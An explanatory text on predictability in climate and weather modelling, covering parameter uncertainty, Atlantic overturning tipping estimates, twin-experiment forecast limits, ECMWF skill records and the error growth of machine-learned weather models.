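The effect of a model's starting state fades as the model runs, but the effect of an error in its parameters does not. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025) compared the two effects in *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction*, again using the five-variable model. They started 1,001 runs from the same state and changed the parameters at random, typically by about 1 per cent. When they changed only two to five parameters that seemed important, the runs spread about as widely as runs from slightly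 different starting states.

Changing all 14 parameters at once gave a much wider spread. According to the paper's abstract, the standard deviations were over 2.5 to 3.5 times those of the initial-condition ensemble. The detailed results show peak increases of over 250 per cent for the thirty-year average of the wind and over 350 per cent for ocean temperature, which would mean standard deviations more than 3.5 and 4.5 times as large. By year 120, about 20 per cent of the runs lay more than three standard deviations from the mean of the initial-condition ensemble.

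Most of the extra spread came from a single parameter that the researchers had at first overlooked, the temperature contrast between land and sea. The other thirteen still mattered, and changing all fourteen together produced about a third more extreme runs than the two separate experiments combined. Because full climate models take so much computing time, modellers often test only a handful of parameters picked by judgement, and could therefore miss the one that matters most.

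Different starting states all lead to the same moving attractor, whereas each set of parameters has its own attractor. An error in B has a similar effect in the energy balance, because it changes the line that all runs approach. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth see no reason in principle why full climate models should behave differently, but the factor of 2.5 to 3.5 comes from a model with five variables. Modellers can also compare each version of a full model with the observed climate and reject the worst, a step the experiment did not include.

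### When the statistics tip

All of this assumes that every run eventually reaches the same moving attractor. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has only one possible long-run climate and intransitive if it has two or more. In an intransitive system, chance may decide which climate prevails. He also described almost intransitive systems, which stay in one climate for a long time and then switch to another, and mentioned the conjecture that ice ages and warm periods alternate in this way. Laboratory experiments with rotating pans of fluid have produced both transitive and intransitive behaviour.

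The ocean half of the five-variable model, which the oceanographer Henry Stommel devised in 1961, shows how a second climate can arise. Cold polar water is dense and sinks, which drives a circulation. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes polar water lighter and works against it. Let s be the salinity difference between low and high latitudes, scaled so that at s = 1 it exactly cancels the effect of temperature. The strength of the circulation is then 1 − s. If fresh water raises s at a rate p, and the circulation reduces it by mixing, holding the temperature difference fixed gives

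ds/dt = p − |1 − s|s

When p is below 0.25, the circulation has two stable states, one strong and one weak and reversed:

| Fresh water, p | Strong state | Reversed state | Recovery rate of strong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.26 | None | −0.21 | None |

As p rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the strong circulation weakens by a sixth. Just beyond 0.25 it no longer exists, and the system tips into the reversed state. Reducing p to 0.24 does not restore the strong circulation, because the reversed state is stable there too. So knowing only that p is 0.20 is not enough to tell which climate the system is in. If a changing climate brings an ensemble close to the threshold, random weather can tip some runs and not others, and the ensemble average then describes none of the runs.

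The real counterpart of the circulation in Stommel's model is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty surface water northwards. The water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. A collapse would cool north-western Europe and shift tropical rainfall. Global warming adds fresh water to the North Atlantic through rain and melting ice, but nobody knows whether the real circulation has a threshold like the one in Stommel's model, or how near it is.

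The recovery rate, in the last column of the table, offers a way to find out. It is how quickly the circulation returns to normal after a small disturbance, and it falls to zero at the threshold. As it falls, fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, looked for these changes in sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870, which they used as a stand-in because direct, continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004. They found both changes and, assuming a steady approach to a threshold of the simplest type, estimated a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095.

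In Stommel's model, the square of the recovery rate is 1 − 4p, so it falls in a straight line if fresh water increases steadily. If measurements suggest that the square has fallen from 1 to 0.5 over the past century, it would reach zero in another century at that pace. If its true present value is 0.7, it would take 233 years. A modest error in measuring fluctuations can move the predicted date by more than a century, even if the equation is right.

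*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami et al., 2024) describes three sources of error in estimating when the Atlantic overturning circulation might tip. The method assumes a particular way of tipping, the temperature record may not track the circulation faithfully, and researchers have to fill gaps in the early ship measurements, which alters the size of the fluctuations. When the researchers applied the same method to other versions of the temperature record and other stand-ins for the circulation, the estimated dates ran from 2050 to 8065. These results don't show that the circulation is safe, but they show that the historical data cannot supply a date and that the earlier 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095 left out most of the uncertainty.

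Later work has relied more on climate models, with mixed results. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, made the Atlantic overturning circulation collapse in a full climate model by slowly adding fresh water for more than 1,700 simulated years, so tipping is not limited to toy models. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse gas levels or large amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and water had to sink elsewhere to replace it. Baker and colleagues consider a collapse this century unlikely.

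In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) looked at models whose runs continue for centuries after 2100. The overturning circulation became extremely weak in every model under high emissions, and in some under intermediate or low emissions. A run that stops in 2100 can therefore miss a shutdown that this century's warming has set in motion. Because the models share coarse ocean grids and uncertain rates of ice melt, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The results support treating a shutdown as a risk that grows with emissions, but they do not establish the threshold or the year.

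## Error growth and forecast skill in physics-based weather models

Weather services can check their forecasts every day, and the results show practical predictability, which is how far ahead current models and data can produce useful forecasts. Intrinsic predictability, the limit with nearly perfect models and data, is harder to estimate because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Researchers instead run a model twice from nearly identical starting states and measure how long the runs stay alike. In this twin experiment, one run represents the real weather and the other represents a forecast by a perfect model with almost perfect data.

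### How twins drift apart

To measure the gap between twins, researchers often use the difference total energy:

½[(Δu)² + (Δv)² + 3.5(ΔT)²]

Here Δu and Δv are the differences between the two runs in eastward and northward wind, and ΔT is the difference in temperature. The factor 3.5 converts temperature differences into units of energy. Without the temperature term, the formula gives the difference kinetic energy. Researchers average the energy over a region or the globe. It stops rising once the runs are no more alike than the weather on two random dates in the same season, a level meteorologists call saturation. The average squared difference in a quantity with variance σ² is then 2σ², because the two runs' values are unrelated.

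Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, ran twin simulations with a global model whose grid has about two billion cells, each 4 kilometres wide, fine enough to simulate most deep thunderstorms directly. The control run started from the weather of 19 October 2012. Judt copied its state on 20, 25 and 30 October, added random temperature changes of about 0.01 °C to each copy, and ran all three copies to 9 November. In the energy formula, 0.01 °C counts as much as a wind difference of 2 centimetres per second, far less than any observing network can detect.

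In the first twelve hours, the twin simulations diverged wherever there were thunderstorms, mainly in the tropical rain belt and along fronts. A tiny temperature difference can change when a storm forms, and the heat that the storm releases makes the difference much larger. At first the difference energy doubled in less than an hour. The growth slowed steadily, but after two days the energy had risen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

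Meanwhile the differences spread away from the storms. Judt suspects that they were carried by gravity waves, ripples that form when rising air displaces the air around it and gravity pulls that air back. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, attribute this stage to the winds that blow outwards from storms. As the large-scale flow adjusts to the disturbance, the twin simulations begin to differ in whole weather systems.

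From about day 2 to day 13, the differences grew along with the low-pressure systems, which draw their energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. The difference energy doubled about every 39 hours in this period and saturated on day 17. Because only the longest of the three pairs ran that long, Judt puts the limit for the lower atmosphere at two to three weeks. *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* used the same runs to compare regions and found a limit of more than 20 days in the tropics and a little over two weeks elsewhere.

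Judt concluded that the early slowdown in growth confirms Lorenz's idea of a limit that no reduction in the starting error can remove. The runs fit that idea but cannot establish it, because a model with a finite number of cells has a fastest possible growth rate. Reducing the starting error in such a model therefore always extends the forecast, if only by minutes. In a blog article also called *The real butterfly effect*, Leung estimated that a model needs cells of about 250 metres to show the fast growth properly. In Leung's coarser runs, errors grew at all scales at once instead of spreading from small scales to large ones, much as they did in Judt's.

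### What better starting data would buy

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested how much forecasts would gain from more accurate starting states. The researchers ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016, with ten runs per ensemble. The starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere in one set of ensembles, and by a tenth as much in the other. The spread between runs stopped growing after 10 to 12 days in the first set and 14 to 15 days in the second. Two runs of an American model with a 3-kilometre grid diverged at about the same pace over the ten days they covered.

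In one example of this loss of skill, a 15-day forecast for 8 January 2016 missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe. One of the runs with the tiny changes predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or a little above.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the spread with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

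where ε is the error energy as a fraction of its saturated value. The number a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b is the rate at which thunderstorms and other small motions add error even when ε is almost zero. If b were zero, each tenfold cut in the starting error would add the same amount of time. With b above zero, the time from a starting error ε₀ to a later error ε₁ is

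T = 1/(a + b) × ln[(aε₁ + b)(1 − ε₀) / ((aε₀ + b)(1 − ε₁))]

and it stays finite even if ε₀ is zero. The table uses round, illustrative values: a = 0.5 per day, b = 0.001 per day and a starting ε of 0.01. Because ε is an energy, halving the error in the wind cuts ε to a quarter.

| Cut in starting wind error | Starting ε | Days until error reaches half its maximum | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
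| None | 0.01 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.0064 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 0.000001 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 12.4 | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues' own estimates are similar. Cutting the starting errors by 20 per cent would extend forecasts by about one day, a 50 per cent cut would add two days, and a 90 per cent cut three to five days. Further cuts would add only hours or even minutes. These gains apply to large weather systems. Even with the tiny starting errors, forecasts of motions less than 200 kilometres wide were worthless within three days, and forecasts of those less than 1,000 kilometres wide were worthless within ten.

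Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, looked for the point at which reducing errors in the starting state stops improving forecasts. For 12 dates spread over a year, they reduced ECMWF's estimated starting errors in steps from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The model's grid cells were 40 kilometres wide, so they used a stochastic parameterisation to represent the random effects of storms. Perfecting the starting state extended the forecast limit by four to five days, and cutting the errors by about 90 per cent achieved nearly all of that gain. At current error levels, errors grew mainly through large-scale dry motions. Growth that started in clouds became dominant only once the starting errors had fallen by about 90 per cent. Replacing the stochastic scheme with an ordinary convection scheme made the limit 5 to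 10 per cent longer, but only for small starting errors.

These studies used few dates, so they could give only broad averages. A successor project, *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts* (Craig and Selz, 2025), used 20-member ensembles from 183 dates over two years, with starting errors at 100, 10 and 1 per cent of today's level. The fast growth from small errors lasted only about a day. After that, the large-scale flow of the region and season set the growth rate, as it does for today's errors. Better data would therefore help most where forecasts are already good and least where they are poor. In the northern middle latitudes, the potential gain was much smaller in summer than in winter. Craig and Selz call these results preliminary because they have not yet tested them for statistical significance.

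An ensemble's runs often spread apart where there are many storms. *Isolating flow-dependent uncertainty in ensemble reanalysis data* (Schoeller and Pfahl, 2026) points to larger errors at the start of the forecast, because satellite readings are less certain in cloudy air and aircraft avoid severe storms. This is a simpler explanation than small errors growing to larger scales. If it is right, better observations inside clouds would improve forecasts without changing the intrinsic limit of predictability.

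### The forecasting record

Weather services score real forecasts with the anomaly correlation, which measures how well a forecast places departures from normal weather. For each grid point, let f be the forecast value minus the normal value for that date, and let a be the observed value minus the same normal. Then

r = Σfa / √(Σf² × Σa²)

The anomaly correlation, r, measures how closely a forecast's departures from normal weather match the observed ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one unrelated to the outcome scores about 0. Meteorologists usually calculate it for the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, where the pattern of high and low pressure is clear. If the forecast varies as much as the real atmosphere, with variance σ², its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). At r = 0.5, this equals σ², the error from forecasting normal weather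 every day. The usual threshold for a useful forecast is slightly stricter, at 0.6.

By this measure, ECMWF forecasts were useful out to 7 days in the late 1980s. Zhang and colleagues put the range at about 10 days three decades later, a gain of about one day per decade. Hurricane track forecasts have also improved. In 2016, the average five-day error for Atlantic storms was smaller than the two-day error in 1990.

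ECMWF uses a stricter headline score, the number of days until the correlation falls to 80 per cent. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found that this score had stayed high over the past year but showed no clear improvement. They attribute this to variations within and between years, which hide small gains, and to the single forecast having improved less than the ensemble. According to Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, an upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores from any single upgrade since 2011.

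That upgrade changed how the model represents its own uncertainty. The previous scheme, which randomly altered the output of the parameterisations, created or destroyed small amounts of energy and moisture. The new scheme introduces randomness within the parameterisations and avoids this. ECMWF also began using temperature readings from ordinary weather stations to estimate the starting state of the atmosphere.

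About a quarter of the improvement in ECMWF's forecasts between 2002 and 2018 came from better observations. This estimate relies on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, which feeds decades of past observations through one fixed version of its forecasting system. Forecasts from ERA5 can therefore improve over the years only because the observations do. In a comparison that Craig and Selz cite, ECMWF's working forecasts gained 1.1 days over that period by the 80 per cent measure, and the ERA5 forecasts gained 0.3 days. The rest of the improvement came from better models and better data assimilation, the procedure that combines new observations with a short earlier forecast to estimate the present state. The comparison does not show how much each contributed.

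Twin experiments suggest that improving data assimilation would extend forecasts the most. Craig and Selz measured how long forecasts take to reach half of the saturated error. ECMWF's real forecasts take 7 days. A perfect model would take 8.5 days if it started with today's errors in the initial state, and 13 days if its initial state were nearly perfect. Each new estimate of the present state keeps only part of the information in the previous one, so observations older than about five days have almost no influence on a forecast. Craig and Selz think that forecasters could extract more from the observations they already have.

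### What stays predictable after two weeks

Forecasts of whole months and seasons rely on the slow parts of the climate system, and Lorenz called them climatic prediction of the first kind. Slingo and Palmer trace seasonal forecasting to a 1981 paper by Jule Charney and Jagadish Shukla, who simulated average July weather without any unusual sea temperatures or soil moisture. In their simulations, ordinary weather alone could produce most of the observed year-to-year variation in the middle latitudes, but not in the tropics. Much of the tropical variation must therefore come from the ocean and land surface, which change slowly enough to forecast.

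The most important example is El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that occurs every few years and lasts several months or more. Its cold counterpart is La Niña. El Niño shifts rainfall around the tropics and affects weather in North and South America. Its start is hard to forecast because bursts of westerly wind can help trigger it, and those bursts are weather. Its end is easier to forecast because it depends on slow movements of water along the equator.

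Haiden and Chevallier call ECMWF's seasonal skill in 2025 modest, in a year without a strong El Niño or La Niña to help the forecasts. The seasonal forecasts captured the broad pattern of northern summer temperatures but missed a cold winter in North America. Forecast skill in the second week has risen steadily, but the trend in weeks three and four is only marginally significant.

Seasonal forecasts also need more correction than weather forecasts, because a model that couples ocean and atmosphere drifts towards its own climate. Forecasters run the model on past seasons and adjust its output to correct for the errors they find. This adjustment assumes that the climate has not changed. Slingo and Palmer report that the forecast for the British winter of 2009–10 gave a 20 per cent chance of a cold winter when forecasters adjusted it against the previous 40 years. The chance would have been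 more than 40 per cent if they had adjusted the same forecast against the previous ten years.

The Madden–Julian oscillation is a pulse of cloud and rain that drifts eastwards around the tropics in one to two months. Good models can forecast it roughly three to four weeks ahead. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) compared a simple linear model with random noise against 46-day ensemble runs of a full forecasting model from starting dates between 1900 and 2010. The simple model's forecasts had more uncertainty in the strength of the pulse but about the same uncertainty in its position, which suggests that the pulse's eastward movement is regular enough to forecast without a detailed model.

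The oscillation also affects weather far from the tropics. Berner, Jaye and colleagues (2026), in *On the state-dependent predictability horizon in dynamical and AI forecasts*, found that forecasts several weeks ahead were significantly better in some regions during El Niño, La Niña and certain phases of the oscillation. Averaging over all regions and dates hides this improvement.

Long-range forecasts work best in the tropics, which also have the longest predictability limit in twin experiments. Yet *Mid-latitude versus tropical scales of predictability and their implications for forecasting*, which tested rainfall forecasts, describes tropical weather as hard to predict even a short time ahead. Both findings can hold if a poor model or starting state keeps practical predictability in the tropics far below the intrinsic limit.

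### A model's limit and the atmosphere's

A twin experiment measures how predictable the model is. Hurricane Sandy formed during the weeks that Judt simulated, and neither the control run nor its twin reproduced the storm's real track, but this did not affect the result because the control run was treated as the truth. The estimated limit will be too short if small disturbances grow faster in the model than in the real atmosphere, and too long if they grow more slowly.

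Estimates of how far ahead daily weather can be predicted have probably been too long. Errors doubled in about five days in the first global models, and in 1.2 to 1.7 days in models of the 1990s and early 2000s. Judt's figure of 1.8 days for the 500-hectopascal height suggests that the rate has settled. But Zhang and colleagues warn that finer models will resolve more small-scale instabilities, which would make their own limit somewhat optimistic. A learned weather model has shown skill at 30 days, which suggests a longer limit, but Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, found its starting states by working backwards from the weather that followed.

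Seasonal forecasting models can make the atmosphere look less predictable than it is. The best-known case concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that largely determines whether northern Europe has a mild, wet winter or a cold, dry one. In the 2010s, researchers at Britain's Met Office and elsewhere noticed that the average of their ensemble forecasts predicted the real oscillation better than it predicted the individual forecasts in the ensemble. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox.

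Each run in an ensemble contains a signal, which all the runs share because they start from the same ocean, and noise of its own. Averaging many runs cancels the noise and leaves the signal. If the signal accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in a single run, the average of a very large ensemble will have a correlation of √0.09, or 0.3, with any further run of the model. If the model behaved like the atmosphere, the real winter would be like one more run, and the correlation with reality would also be about 0.3. If it is instead 0.6, the ensemble average correlates twice as strongly with reality as with the model's own runs.

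A twin experiment with this model would put the achievable correlation at half its true value. The ensemble would also be underconfident, because its average varies too little from winter to winter and its runs scatter too widely around that average. Forecasters can correct for this by scaling up the average, but they need many runs to find such a weak signal. With the numbers above, an ensemble of 20 runs would reach a correlation of 0.49 with reality, and one of 100 runs 0.57.

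Researchers have not agreed on what causes the mismatch, and its size is uncertain because the records cover only a few decades of winters. One suggestion is that coarse models resolve eddies poorly and so underestimate how strongly passing storms reinforce a shift in the jet stream. A shift started by the ocean would then fade in the model but persist in the real atmosphere, and the model's signal would be too weak.

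## Machine-learned weather and climate models trained on coarse data

Parameterisations are a major source of error in physics-based models. A learned weather model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and it has no written parameterisations. Its developers set the weights by training it on decades of past weather. Learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many standard scores for forecasts up to about ten days ahead. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as physics-based models.

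Yet tiny errors grow far more slowly in these models than the theory of a fixed forecast limit predicts. Either the models lack something the atmosphere has, or small errors affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

### How a network learns the next state

Developers usually train the network on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather. The network takes the state x at one time and returns an estimate of the state a fixed step later:

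x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

The step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. A training program compares the estimate with the ERA5 state for that time, calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over about 40 years of weather until the error stops falling. To make a ten-day forecast with a one-day step, the trained network runs ten times, starting each run after the first from its previous output.

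Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, represents the atmosphere with 69 quantities (five variables at 13 heights and four at the surface) at about a million points, or 72 million numbers. It has about 260 million weights. Its points are a quarter of a degree apart, about 28 kilometres at the equator, and its training data, ERA5, come from a model with cells about 31 kilometres wide. The data also leave out some of that model's variables and everything that happens between one step and the next. The network therefore receives only averages from before and after a thunderstorm. Where storms usually follow a certain pattern of heat and moisture, training builds their average effect into the weights. The weights then contain an implicit parameterisation, much like the cubic that stands in for the fast variables of Lorenz 96.

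Meteorologists long doubted that past data alone could produce good forecasts. They had in mind finding a past day that closely resembled today and forecasting whatever had followed it. By one estimate, this would take about 10³⁰ years of records, because two global weather patterns almost never match closely. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest several reasons why neural networks manage with 40 years of data. A network fits a smooth function through all the examples instead of searching for a close match, and it can apply what it learns from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. The paper also argues that coarse data helps because it leaves out the small motions in which errors grow fastest.

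Training also determines what a network forecasts when the data allow more than one outcome. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 20 hectopascals at either A or B, with equal chances. A forecast that puts the whole storm at A has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 20² + 20² = 800 if it is wrong, so 400 on average. A forecast of a 10-hectopascal drop at both places always has an error of 10² + 10² = 200. Training on squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though a half-strength storm at both places never happens, an effect meteorologists call blurring.

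### The missing fast growth

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather from sets of nearly identical starting states. When the starting differences were as large as today's real uncertainty, the runs drifted apart roughly as they do in a physics-based model. When the differences were tiny, they did not show the very rapid early growth that physics-based models produce around thunderstorms. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the weather has no fixed limit of predictability.

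Because a single model might have been an exception, Selz and Craig repeated the test on six learned models of very different design in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). The models ranged in size from NeuralGCM and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with 31 and 37 million weights, to Microsoft's Aurora, with 1.3 billion. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of large-scale air flow and uses a network only for the unresolved processes. All the forecasts began on 26 June 2021, a day of strong storms over North America, with starting differences a thousand times smaller than ECMWF's estimate of the real uncertainty in its starting conditions. For comparison, Selz and Craig also used ICON, a German physics-based model with cells 2.5 kilometres wide.

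None of the six models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors did not grow fast. In others, errors grew fast and the forecasts seemed to have a limit, but the cause was numerical noise from the computer's arithmetic. Some models behaved differently on an ordinary processor than on a graphics chip. Since size and design made almost no difference, Selz and Craig suspected the training data. According to *AI Meets Its Match* in Eos, errors in measuring the atmosphere are still much too large for the missing growth to matter much in today's forecasts.

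Newer learned models make their own ensembles by feeding random numbers into the network, so that each run gives a different plausible outcome. Developers train several of them on the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two runs picked at random and y is what happened. The first term raises the score when runs miss, and the second lowers it when runs differ from one another. If every run forecasts 10 hectopascals at A in the storm example, the score is 10. If half the runs forecast 20 and half forecast 0, it is 10 − 5, or 5. Lower scores are better, so the score favours varied, sharp runs over identical, blurred ones.

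Chen and colleagues compared four such models with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble over five days, all starting from the same date in June 2021. For patterns at least 4,000 kilometres wide, the learned ensembles' spread grew realistically, and those that began with too little spread caught up within about 12 hours. At 400 kilometres, the physics-based ensemble started with the maximum possible spread. The NeuralGCM ensemble started with less than a tenth as much, so its spread should have grown rapidly, but it fell for a few hours and then levelled off far too low. The other three models, FourCastNet 3, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, started close to the maximum, so the experiment could not show whether they also lack the fast growth at this scale.

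Those three models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but did not transfer energy from small motions to larger ones as the physics-based ensemble did. NeuralGCM, which still solves the flow equations, did transfer energy this way. A map can therefore look realistic even if the motions in it do not interact realistically.

### Forecasting the past

To look for the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a second network on the same pairs of states in reverse, which is possible because nothing in a network's design ties it to the direction of time. The second network estimates yesterday's weather from today's, and they call this estimate a backcast.

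A physics-based model run backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out small differences, amplify them in reverse. In the simplest case, heat flow, a temperature ripple with wavenumber k fades as e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how fast heat spreads. In reverse the ripple grows as e^(κk²t), and the smallest ripples grow fastest, so a rounding error in the sixteenth digit soon swamps everything else. Lorenz's convection equations fail for a related reason. When they run forwards, errors grow along one direction at a rate of 0.91 and shrink along another at 14.57. When they run backwards, errors grow along the second direction at 16 times the forward growth rate.

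The backcasts nevertheless worked. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested both networks, which used a one-degree grid and a 24-hour step, from one starting date in each month of 2020 and 2021. By the usual threshold, an anomaly correlation of 0.6, the forecasts were useful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5 days into the past. This result might have come from ERA5 itself, since observations continually correct its states, so the team repeated the experiment with output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs without observations. The backcasts again had skill, though less than the forecasts. Tiny errors, measured by difference kinetic energy, grew slowly both forward and backward in time.

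A network can make skilful backcasts without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, by which mixing cannot undo itself, because it estimates from past cases what kind of state usually came before one like today's. It does not run the equations in reverse. Suppose departures from normal temperature shrink by a fifth each day, while the weather keeps adding new random ones. If today is 10 degrees above normal, the best guess for tomorrow is 8 degrees above. The best guess for yesterday is also 8, because a long record of such a process has the same statistics forwards and backwards. Ignoring the random part and running the shrinking backwards would give 12.5 degrees above normal for yesterday and 93 for ten days ago.

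Coarse weather data resemble this process because the motions they leave out act on the rest partly as noise, as the Mori–Zwanzig equation implies. The resemblance is imperfect because some irreversible mixing survives in the data, which makes the past harder to predict than the future. In ERA5, this difference in predictability was largest in the tropics, where moist rising air and storms cause most of that mixing.

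### Why leaving out small motions helps

If coarse data are the cause, a network trained on complete data should behave more like the real system. No complete data exist for the atmosphere, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. They trained 12 networks with the same design, six to forecast and six to backcast. Some received only the eight slow variables and others all 264, sampled at intervals equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours of weather.

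The networks closest to real weather models received only the slow variables every six hours. They forecast and backcast well, and tiny errors grew slowly in them. In networks that received all the variables at the shortest interval, backcasts blew up and tiny errors grew quickly, as they do in the equations, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

The table converts the measured growth rates into days of weather, assuming that growth continues at the same rate. The rates vary considerably between starting states.

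| System | Growth rate of tiny errors in the slow variables, per day | Time to grow tenfold | Error in the slow variables after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equations themselves | 4.4 | 13 hours | Not applicable |
| Network, all 264 variables, 36-minute step | 5.4 | 10 hours | 0.038 |
| Network, 8 slow variables, 36-minute step | 0.6 | 3.8 days | 0.0056 |
| Network, 8 slow variables, 6-hour step | 0.6 | 4.1 days | 0.048 |

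A trained network is always slightly wrong, and including the fast variables makes its errors grow eight or nine times as fast, which shortens the useful forecast. The fast variables would do no harm if the equations and the starting state were exact, because the forecast would then be perfect. A network without them still has their average effect in its weights, but errors can no longer grow through them.

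Part of the poor performance of the network with all the variables may also come from a harder learning task, because it had to predict 264 numbers with the same hidden layers that another network used for eight. With the same 36-minute step, its error in the table was already nearly seven times as large after a single step, before errors had much time to grow.

This reasoning reverses the usual rule that finer models forecast better. In a physics-based model, smaller cells reduce numerical errors and the model's reliance on parameterisations, which are the largest source of structural error. A learned model has no separate parameterisations, so it gains less from finer detail, which also makes its errors grow faster.

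Pangu-Weather, a real forecasting model, shows a similar trade-off. Its developers trained four versions, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Accuracy falls as the step shrinks, so they meant the short-step versions only to fill in the hours between longer steps. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version on its own, useful forecasts lasted 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. Tiny errors grew slowly at every scale in the 24-hour version, but in the 1-hour version they grew fast in the smallest motions and then spread to larger ones, as Lorenz's theory predicts.

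Hassanzadeh and colleagues are careful not to call this the real butterfly effect. The fastest growth did not always occur where it was raining, whereas in physics-based models it does. The 1-hour version also behaved unrealistically near the poles and produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Some of the lost skill may come from accumulated error, since every step adds an error and a nine-day forecast takes 9 one-day steps but 216 one-hour steps. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step did not produce fast growth in networks that had only the slow variables. The fast growth in Pangu-Weather must therefore come from either the smaller motions that ERA5 does contain or instabilities in the network, and the experiment does not show which.

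The experiments show more clearly what does not cause the lack of fast error growth than what does. Networks trained on coarse data from PlaSim and Lorenz 96 also lack fast growth, although neither system involves observations. This counts against Selz and Craig's suspicion that the cause is the way analyses blend observations with a model. Blurring cannot be the main cause either, because networks trained on squared error showed fast growth in Lorenz 96 once they had all the data, and GenCast, which blurs very little, does not show it.

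Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard coarse data as an advantage for forecasting large weather patterns several days ahead, but as a defect for representing how the atmosphere works. Ensembles need realistic error growth for their spread to be right several weeks ahead, and the discarded motions may matter for rare extremes and for the response to greenhouse gases. Many weather models already leave out sound waves, with little effect on forecasts because sound hardly affects the weather, but leaving out thunderstorms matters more because they do affect it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that memory and random terms could restore part of what coarse data lose, but warn that bringing back fast error growth may make forecasts worse.

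### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim kept GraphCast's trained weights fixed and adjusted the starting state to reduce the forecast error. They ran a forecast from ERA5, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how the error would change with each number in the starting state. Then they shifted all the numbers to reduce the error and ran the forecast again. They started with two-day forecasts and lengthened them by three days at a time, with up to 100 rounds of adjustment for each length.

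For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent every time. The typical size of the error therefore fell by about 63 per cent. With more precise arithmetic, Vonich and Hakim also fitted 61 forecasts to 32 days of weather each. These forecasts stayed useful, by the 0.6 threshold, for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill until day 33. The adjustments were no larger than the errors that weather services normally make in estimating the present state. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak.

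The starting states that Vonich and Hakim used contain information about the weeks that followed, so only someone who knew the future could have picked them out. GraphCast is still chaotic, and when they added random noise to its starting states, the errors doubled about once a day. Almost any other state that fitted the observations equally well would have produced a wrong forecast long before day 30.

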